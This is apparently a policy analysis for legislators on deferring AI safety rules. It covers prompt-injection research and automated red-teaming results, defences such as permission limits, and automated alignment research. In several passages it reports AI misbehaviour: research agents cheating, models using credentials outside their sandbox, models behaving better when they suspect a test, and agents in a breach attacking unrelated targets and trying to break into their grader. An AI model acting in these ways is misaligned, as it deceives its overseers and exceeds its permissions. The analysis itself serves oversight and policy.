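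The other flaw is the memory error. In older languages such as C, a program can write data outside the memory set aside for it, which sometimes lets an attacker take over the computer. Memory-safe languages, such as Java, which appeared in 1995, prevent this automatically. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, made memory safety practical for software that has to run as fast as C. But Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year were still memory errors. From about then, Google wrote more and more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. Google left most of the old code alone, because engineers gradually find and fix the flaws in it.

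In both cases, a regulator could have required new software to use the fix long before most programmers adopted it. So a legislature told that a defence for AI agents exists should ask what share of the agents in use already have it. If few do, the problem is deployment, which a rule can speed up.

### Why prompt injection may never have a cure

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. David C considers the comparison with "SQL injection" dangerous because language models, unlike databases, don't keep instructions and data apart. The similar names can therefore mislead people into expecting a similar fix. Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, label outside text as data, or scan that text for attacks, but the model itself doesn't enforce the distinction these methods add.

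David C would prefer engineers to think of a language model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone without authority can trick into using its own authority for them. A human equivalent is a hospital clerk with a key to the records room who is persuaded by a visitor to fetch a stranger's file. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model will always be open to such tricks, so engineers should limit what a hijacked model could do and avoid using one where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

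This argument is based on how today's models work, so a future design might still separate instructions from data. The argument also doesn't establish how rare successful attacks could become. Imperfect security may be acceptable if they are rare enough, just as banks employ people even though no training makes every employee immune to fraud.

OpenAI similarly compares prompt injection to online scams in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a December post about its web-browsing agent, and writes that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company sells agents, so it had an incentive to be more optimistic. It has since reported large improvements without claiming to have solved the problem. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections"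 than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no figure.

### How much harder hijacking has become

Defences have often proved weaker than they appeared in their inventors' tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Most of the inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally used a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers had more computing power and feedback than most criminals, though a criminal may need only one success.

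Developers have since started training models against attackers that adapt. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI rewards one AI model, also called GPT-Red, for hijacking other models and rewards those models for resisting and finishing their tasks. In a copy of an earlier hijacking test, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

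OpenAI also found that the training did not reduce the model's ordinary abilities. That matters because a developer can make a model harder to hijack simply by having it refuse more requests. The model may still have weak spots despite the low average. One family of attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says only that its success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol is "below 10%".

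Direct attacks arrive in the conversation. The hijacking bill is mainly about indirect attacks, which arrive in the emails, web pages and files that an agent reads. Indirect attacks still succeed more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, another version of the model, in OpenAI's August results.

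OpenAI published safety results for their successors in October, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). A Chinese news report on those results, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives scores for resisting indirect attacks of 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna, which correspond to failure rates of 2.87% and 4.20%. If the tests were the same, Sol's failure rate fell by about a quarter in two months while Luna's rose. But OpenAI may have made the attacks harder in between, so neither change is good evidence of a trend. To follow progress, a legislature needs a test whose design it controls.

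### What a 2.87% failure rate means

If each attempt independently has a 2.87% chance of hijacking an agent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9713ⁿ

The chance of at least one success passes 50% at 24 attempts and 95% at 103. In 1,000 attempts, the expected number of successes is about 29, and the chance of having none is about two in ten trillion. The standard suggested earlier for a full fix was less than a 1% chance of any success in 1,000 attempts. Meeting it would require a success rate per attempt nearly 3,000 times lower.

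An agent that resists one attack will often resist similar ones, and some tasks are much easier to hijack than others, so real attempts are not independent. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The same model was the most resistant of the 13 in the public competition, where 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded, so the choice of test can change the measured success rate almost tenfold.

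Unlike testers, many criminals can't see how the agent responds, and their failed attempts may expose them. David C recommends monitoring an agent's failed actions, because an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed.

An attacker who finds an attack that works on one organisation's AI system can reuse it against others that run the same system. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same agent and an attacker tries each of them once, with about a 2.9% chance of success. If the results are independent, about 29 hospitals suffer a breach. If the attack works either everywhere or nowhere, there is about a 97% chance that no hospital suffers one and a 3% chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of breaches is the same in both cases, but 1,000 simultaneous breaches would be much harder to contain. A regulator should therefore ask how many organisations depend on the same model, as well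 as how often attacks on it succeed.

### An independent test of how developers train their defences

Developers commonly harden an agent by collecting attacks that work and training the agent to resist them. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested whether a larger collection gives better protection. They attacked a small model with two automated tools, which found 7,132 and 4,282 successful attacks (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

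The model trained on the larger collection of attacks was easier to hijack. New attacks succeeded against it on up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with up to 11 for the model trained on the smaller collection. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the extra examples taught the model little because the tools kept rewording a few attacks. A developer's statement that it has tested an agent against thousands of attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a law should not measure safety by the number of attacks tested.

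The researchers then built a system that rewards an attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. Ready-made attacks succeeded against the resulting agents less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers that revised their attempts about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the same 40 tasks. The team had chosen those tasks because simple attacks worked on them before the training, and the models were small. Even so, a regulator that tested the agents only with ready-made attacks would have missed most of the remaining weakness.

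### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI is also finding flaws in ordinary software much faster than people did. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in other people's programs. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 listed as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the total. At 217 fixes a month, with no new reports, they would need almost two years to clear the rest.

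The ledger may understate the number of fixes, since maintainers can fix a flaw before anyone updates the entry, and some reports may have been too recent to have been dealt with. But a backlog is unsurprising, because a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to confirm each report, write a fix and check that it doesn't break something else. Users then have to install it. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax through a flaw for which a fix had been released two months before they broke in.

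Criminals with a similar model might find the same flaws, so a legislature should not treat a large number of discoveries as evidence that software has become safer. The discoveries may increase the danger until maintainers fix the flaws and users install the fixes.

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can get defences inside the model to users much sooner, because it does not have to wait for customers to install them. After OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of attacks on the Atlas browser, the company trained a more resistant version of the agent and gave it to every user. But each hospital still has to decide which records its agents can open, and correcting those permissions could take as long as updating ordinary software.

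### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A fix for hijacking may be unnecessary if a hijacked agent can do little damage. GPT-Red hijacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and made it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price the system allowed. This minimum still worked after the hijacking, but it was too low to prevent much of the owner's loss. GPT-Red also made the agent cancel another customer's order, which a rule requiring that customer's confirmation could have prevented.

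Security specialists increasingly recommend limits of this kind. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026).

*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) describes a rule of thumb from Meta. Unless a person approves its actions, an AI agent should have at most two of these: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. A hospital agent that reads patients' emails and opens their records would therefore need a person's approval before sending anything out.

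These limits reduce the number of tasks a system can complete. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone, while another, which can't use any tools, reads the outside text. Ordinary software then checks each action against a security policy. With its security guarantees in place, the system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The work that users lose this way is part of C, the running cost of the rule.

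Limits can also fail. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher and OWASP contributor, told Poireault's conference audience that attacks have worked on agents with only two of the three properties in Meta's rule. Lists of pre-approved commands sometimes helped attackers because they already included the commands the attackers needed. Fogel thinks such rules help reduce the damage but are not a complete defence.

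### Whether the small number of incidents is reassuring

People who think businesses can manage the risk themselves can also point to how few successful attacks have become public. Security practitioners put prompt injection first in OWASP's 2026 list of the ten biggest risks from language models, but Coker reports that it would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer succeed and the public count understates the risk.

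That explanation is plausible, but people could also use it to defend belief in a danger that doesn't exist. A legislature could test it by comparing organisations that spend heavily on defences with similar ones that don't. If OWASP is right, the organisations with weak defences should have many more incidents, provided they are required to look for hijackings and report them.

The software developer Simon Willison describes a challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to get an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to leak a secret. None succeeded, which gives the sceptics some support. If the attempts had been independent, a success rate above about 0.05% would probably have produced at least one leak. But the agent was told never to reveal credentials, run commands or send out data because of something in an email. An agent whose job is to act on emails would be harder to protect. Willison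 thinks developers' training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using agents where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

A low number of incidents is evidence that H, the ordinary harm in each period, is currently small. It is weaker evidence about D, the loss if the legislature acts too late, because a rare disaster may not appear in a short record. It also does not show that businesses are already restricting their agents. OWASP's practitioners moved "excessive agency", which includes giving an AI system more permissions than it needs, from sixth place to third this year, and Fogel says that most organisations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them.

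Binding limits on permissions could change the result of the worked example. Suppose they cost 3 during the deferral, reduce the ordinary harm from 6 to 2, and reduce D from 300 to 100 because the agents that hospitals come to depend on can do less damage. Deferring the full requirement then costs 3 + 2 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 100) = 11.78, compared with 15.2 for acting now and 18.78 for deferring without limits. If the limits reduce only the ordinary harm, deferring costs 17.78, so acting now is still better. A legislature that relies on such limits should therefore make sure they cover the actions that could cause the largest losses, even if other attacks are more common.

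### Which rules need a cure first

| Rule | Does it need a cure first? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may sell an agent that attackers can hijack | Yes | A way to verify the cure |
| Attacks on an agent must not succeed more often than a set limit | No, if some agents already meet the limit | Independent testers who adapt their attacks |
| An agent may not take certain actions without a person's approval | No | Software outside the model that enforces the limit |
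| Businesses must record agents' actions and report hijackings | No | An agreed definition of a hijacking |
| Companies must repair reported flaws by a deadline | No, but each flaw needs its own repair | Enough people to write and check the repairs |

A law requiring that AI agents be impossible to hijack would in effect ban them today, so a legislature could reasonably defer that requirement or replace it with a standard that the best agents already meet. It has much less reason to defer limits on agents' permissions, because those limits can work now and a technical fix is needed only before lifting them. For example, a hospital could let its agent send out records without approval once independent testers had shown that attackers almost never succeed in hijacking it.

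Repair deadlines require more care because a volunteer who maintains a free program might abandon it rather than face penalties over hundreds of AI-generated reports of flaws, and then nobody would fix them. The legislature could avoid this by applying the deadlines to companies that sell products containing the program, since they can pay for the repairs.

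## How alignment fixes have fared

Developers have also promised to solve alignment by specific dates. OpenAI made the best-known of these promises in July 2023, and a legislature could easily have used it as a reason to wait.

### A promise to solve the problem by 2027

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. It created a team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up the work. To count as a success, a solution would have to come with evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

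OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when both leaders left. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never got anything close to the promised computing power. One said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the second schedule, nobody could have shown before July 2026 that the company was behind.

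Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised share would have shrunk over time, because the 20% applied only to the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If its total computing power doubled every six months, that 20% would equal 1.25% of the total two years later. A legislature that relies on such a pledge should ask for a share of current computing power, measured every quarter and checked by an auditor.

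The team did produce some useful research. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), the team used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the much stronger GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a system that knows more than they do. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor, but not as well as when it learned from correct answers. The team also launched a $10 million grant programme, but never built the automated researcher.

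No team or budget is now assigned to meeting the July 2027 date. OpenAI still works on alignment, but its current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes the statement as a sign of growing agreement in the industry. The problem is therefore still unsolved by OpenAI's own definition. Mullins's scoring rule would count the forecast as correct if a solution came by about September 2028, but a legislature should base its estimate of p, the chance that the fix arrives during a deferral, on what researchers have achieved since the forecast, not on the old date.

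### What automated researchers can do

Researchers at Anthropic have since built a limited version of the automated researcher. Leike moved there in 2024, and in 2026 he helped set AI agents to work on the supervision problem his old team had posed. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents did better than human researchers. The agents were scored on a scale from 0, when the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, to 1, when it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Anthropic reports that nine agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The experimenters could calculate that score only because they had the correct answers, which nobody would have for a system whose work people can't check.

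*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to fix ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, prompt injection and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model with two to seven billion parameters. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden.

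The best methods improved the models on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure.

The comparison with people is less clear. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers worked on. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals closed 20% on average, but the agents' advantage over the best human proposal was only 20%. The agents could also try about 150 methods and keep the best, whereas the people never saw how their ideas performed. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They think the agents are most useful for finding promising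 methods that people can refine. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Anthropic also ran a test closer to OpenAI's original plan, in which weaker models would align stronger ones. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. The method used just over 2,000 training examples, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic's normal process requires.

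These results are good evidence that AI can speed up the invention of fixes for failures researchers can already measure. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that it didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%), but it relied partly on the agents writing down what they were doing, which future models may not do.

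### Why a better score may not show that a fix works

A developer might test its models in a sandbox, a closed environment they are supposed to stay inside. Suppose its old model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 40% of scenarios, and its new model does so in only 4%.

The new model may be better aligned, or it may only be better at recognising tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

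Suspecting a test could by itself produce an improvement as large as the one in the sandbox. Suppose the new model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and otherwise uses outside credentials 40% of the time, as the old one did. If it suspects a test in 90% of scenarios, it will use them in 4% of scenarios without being any better aligned. A model can suspect a test without changing what it does, so the improvement could also be real. But a legislature can't tell from the two rates how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use.

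To check whether a model behaves better in tests than in real use, evaluators can hide tests among real tasks, or suppress the internal signals the model produces when it recognises a test and see whether it then behaves worse. They can also compare test results with incidents after release. A developer that cites a falling failure rate as evidence of a fix should report at least one of these checks.

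Training can also improve a score without fixing the underlying problem. A model trained until it passes an alignment benchmark may learn to behave well generally, or only in situations that resemble the benchmark. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that outsiders often can't tell which has happened, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Chen and colleagues found on a small scale that when their agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so they used several and hid one.

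Choosing the best of many attempts exaggerates progress too. If researchers scored 150 methods that did nothing, and each score had a random error of the same typical size, the best would typically look about 2.6 standard errors better than no method. Testing the winner again on new data removes most of this exaggeration. A legislature should therefore ask how many methods a developer tried and whether the reported score comes from a fresh test.

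A test can miss a failure that is rare but serious. If an agent sabotages one task in 100,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of catching it, but a company that gives the agent a million tasks a day should expect it to sabotage ten of them.

### Research that is hard to score

Many alignment problems have no benchmark for agents to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI systems could help with these problems by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time.

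With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, and almost all the models were statistically close to guessing. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The sample is too small to rank the models, but it provides no evidence that models that are good at other work are also good at judging research.

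The researchers also often disagreed with each other. Before they discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. After discussion, it rose to 68% among judgements they felt strongly about, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only pairs with a clear difference in score. If experts can't agree on which research is promising, developers will struggle to train a model to judge it, and regulators will struggle to check the model's judgement.

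*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if developers automate this work anyway, the research could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the AI agents doing it aren't deliberately sabotaging it. For example, agents might run a hundred experiments that all share a mistake their reviewers can't recognise, and the volume of evidence would make the conclusion look stronger. Chen and colleagues accept that automation is more dangerous where flawed human judgement decides whether a fix works, and they chose failures that have benchmarks partly for that reason.

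A fix has to be invented, verified and deployed. The August experiments suggest that AI can greatly speed up invention for measurable failures, but TASTE gives little reason to expect the same for verification. With the earlier figures of one year for each stage and two years until the danger, instant invention would raise the chance that the fix arrives before the danger from 30% to 44%. That gain disappears if the danger also comes in one year instead of two.

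### Low risk because models are still weak

METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic's research speed, has also reviewed the company's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The argument rests on several claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that existing safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. Anthropic acknowledges that the models' capabilities could change suddenly as they get larger.

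Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than evidence that alignment training or safeguards had worked. They thought the report fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment confidently, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions.

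In October 2025, METR gave limited capabilities as one reason for accepting that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low. Models have become much more capable since then, so this reason gets weaker with each release. A legislature could easily mistake a low risk rating for a sign that the alignment fix is close. In the worked example, weak models keep H, the ordinary harm in each period, low for now, but they don't raise p.

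### Proposals to pace development

If safety research needs more time than developers are giving it, a government could slow the development of more capable models. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets out four ways to do this.

- The government could temporarily ban improvements to the most capable models.
- It could set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for published safety research.
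- It could let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- It could cap the risk that each company may create, at perhaps 1% existential risk a month, as judged by independent assessors with access like an employee's.

Auditors would struggle to enforce the second option if they had to decide which research was really about safety. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish nearly everything they do with the safety share, so a company that used that share to improve its models would be giving the results to its competitors.

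The group prefers the risk cap if assessors can apply it well, because a company could then move faster when it had good evidence of safety. But nobody has a settled way to measure the risk, and assessors would have to estimate it under pressure from companies and possibly the government. The group also admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group wrote the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative.

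### How productive safety research would have to be

A government that slows development may want to promise both that the danger will stay below some level and that the delay won't let a rival country take the lead. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan works out the consequences of this uncertainty by modeling a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Unlike an adaptive speed limit, which deals with uncertainty about the danger, Gan's model deals with uncertainty about how much safety research reduces it.

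The danger of catastrophe in each month is

(A + Bv)e^(−S)

- A is the danger of operating a model as capable as the current one.
- B is the danger added by each unit of further capability, and v is the speed at which capability improves.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger.

Pausing sets v to zero but leaves A unchanged, so it is worthwhile only if it avoids more danger later than it adds by extending the time spent with the current model. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger, including the danger from later models.

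Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, which gave them "for the sake of example". They cover the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of AI irreversibly escaping human control. With assessors capping the risk, the chance falls to about 40%. Gan treats that fall as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce it. The fitted productivity is 8.3% of all later danger removed by a month of research at the usual 5% of computing power.

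The government in his example wants to keep the danger below about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and to delay no advance by more than 12 months. Without safety knowledge, just operating the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so the danger would have to be halved about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline is 18 + 12 = 30 months. The productivity of safety research therefore has to be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times the fitted value. If it is lower, no policy can meet both goals.

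Meeting that minimum isn't enough, because a developer that puts everything into safety never builds the next model. Gan proposes a policy he calls learn-then-replay. For the first year, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research and builds nothing more capable. It then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, the same development work takes 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety.

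| Lowest productivity the government can't rule out (fitted value = 1) | Can it keep both promises? | Lowest cost found, as a share of five years of customer services |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, by learn-then-replay | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, after 7.5 months of learning | 4.1% |

At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. The 13% loss is harder to bear than it sounds because customers get nothing for the first 30 months. Few companies would survive that without public money, and a government would struggle to justify the wait to hospitals that had come to depend on their agents.

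The inputs are judgements, and other forecasters put the danger much lower. Surveys of AI researchers give median chances of 5% to 10%. Gan shows that the productivity thresholds stay the same if the danger and the ceiling fall in proportion. If only the danger falls, the thresholds are easier to meet. With the same ceiling, half the danger would require one fewer halving, which lowers the minimum productivity from 0.57 to about 0.47.

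Gan's results are more sensitive to whether safety knowledge gained on today's models still works on later ones. If half of it is lost as capability rises, learn-then-replay needs research productivity to be higher than the fitted value. There is little evidence on how much would be lost. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but the final model in Gan's scenario would differ from today's in much more than size.

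This also affects when to slow down. The AI Futures Project would use most of the extra time late in the period, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the beginning, even if research becomes three times as productive by the end, because early knowledge protects every later model. A later pause is clearly better only if research becomes more productive and half the early knowledge is lost. Even then, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 48 percentage points instead of 45.

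If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make matters worse. In the scenario, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer with dangerous models. Fixed shares make the length of the delay predictable, but the risk then depends on how research goes. A cap on danger limits the risk but leaves the length of the delay uncertain. If research is half as productive as expected, the delay grows from 12 months to 25. A legislature choosing between the two policies has to decide which of these uncertainties to accept.

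Gan assumes that regulators can measure the danger and that companies obey the rule, both of which would be difficult in practice. His most useful advice for a legislature is to ask how unproductive safety research could plausibly be. An estimate of average productivity can't support a guarantee, since research may well turn out worse than average.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks safety research has recently become productive enough to justify a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that delaying critical capabilities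 by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment.

The breach of Hugging Face in July also influenced Amodei. OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. He wants independent evaluators inside every leading company, limits on the pace of progress agreed among democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination.

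Extra time helps more when the fix is closer. With the earlier averages of three years for the fix and two for the danger, the fix comes first 40% of the time. A slowdown that guaranteed one more year before the danger could arrive would raise this chance to 57%, and two more years would raise it to 69%. But if the fix takes ten years on average, two more years raise the chance only from 17% to 32%.

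Amodei's critics at the AI Futures Project think a longer wait for alignment fixes is more realistic. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. He wants a slowdown of many years, which probably requires an agreement with China because the American lead is too short. In the November essay Lifland is answering, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) maintains that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

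Others object to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. Anthropic's first voluntary step is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei describes it as a small experiment, and his November essay also proposes legislation with risk assessments, audits and speed limits.

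Amodei's argument doesn't support deferring a safety rule, because deferral, unlike a slowdown, doesn't give researchers more time before the danger arrives. He also expects some of the coordination to need government support, because companies face legal obstacles to agreeing on a pace among themselves.

### The case that alignment will improve without new rules

Opponents of new rules can reasonably argue that much has improved without them. In the August experiments, automated researchers found methods that reduced all ten failures they worked on, and no rule required the work. Companies have a commercial reason to continue, since few customers want an agent that lies about its work or takes credentials it shouldn't have. Amodei adds that competition for staff spreads good practices, because companies copy a rival's safety measure once they lose recruits over it. Cotra notes that after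 the recent incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

AI could strengthen these incentives by making alignment work cheap. If an agent costs $4 an hour and finds a good method within a day, a company can afford to work on every failure it can measure. Each generation of models could then help align the next, as Sonnet 5 did with Opus 4.8, and researchers would only have to extend their methods slightly each time. A law that required today's methods could slow this down. On this view, alignment may improve steadily without ever having one dramatic breakthrough, and a legislature that waits for a breakthrough will overlook that progress.

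This is a good argument against requiring a particular alignment method, and it makes a fairly high p plausible for failures that customers notice and benchmarks measure. It is much weaker for a failure that stays hidden until a model is capable enough to do serious damage. Until the failure is discovered, customers can't punish the company for it and automated researchers have no score to improve. A small mistake could also pass from one generation of models to the next if the model checking the work shares it. Pachocki and Amodei, who know their companies' unpublished results and would profit from moving quickly, both think development should slow down.

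To test the optimistic view, a legislature could ask developers to predict, before each release, how often the model will deceive users or exceed its permissions in real work. If alignment is improving as quickly as the benchmarks suggest, each generation should cause fewer serious incidents per task, including kinds that no benchmark covers. Developers would have to count those incidents the same way and report them all, which they are unlikely to do unless a rule requires it.

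## Writing a deferral that ends

A legislature that decides to wait has to write into law what it is waiting for and what happens if that never comes. The European Union and California have held back AI safety rules since 2024, and their experience is the best available guide to drafting a deferral.

### Europe's missing standards

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These are either used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, education and border control, or are part of products such as medical devices. Developers must check the training data, document how the system works, allow people to oversee it and protect it from attack. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products.

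The expected fix was a set of harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Products that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. A company can comply without following them, but it then has to work out what the law requires and persuade a regulator that its reading is right. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the history. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. In June 2025 the Commission extended the deadline to August, and they missed that too.

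The second deadline was never realistic, because the standards bodies had failed to finish in 23 months and had about two months left when the Commission updated its request. The first standard, on how AI companies should manage quality, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the original request, and the others were still unfinished then.

More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. A Commission spokesman ruled one out, but four months later the Commission proposed a delay. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission would first confirm that companies had enough support, which could mean standards or its own guidelines. The duties would start six months later for the listed uses and 12 months later for products. If the Commission never confirmed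 this, they would still start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. These are backstop dates, when a deferred rule applies whether or not the fix has arrived.

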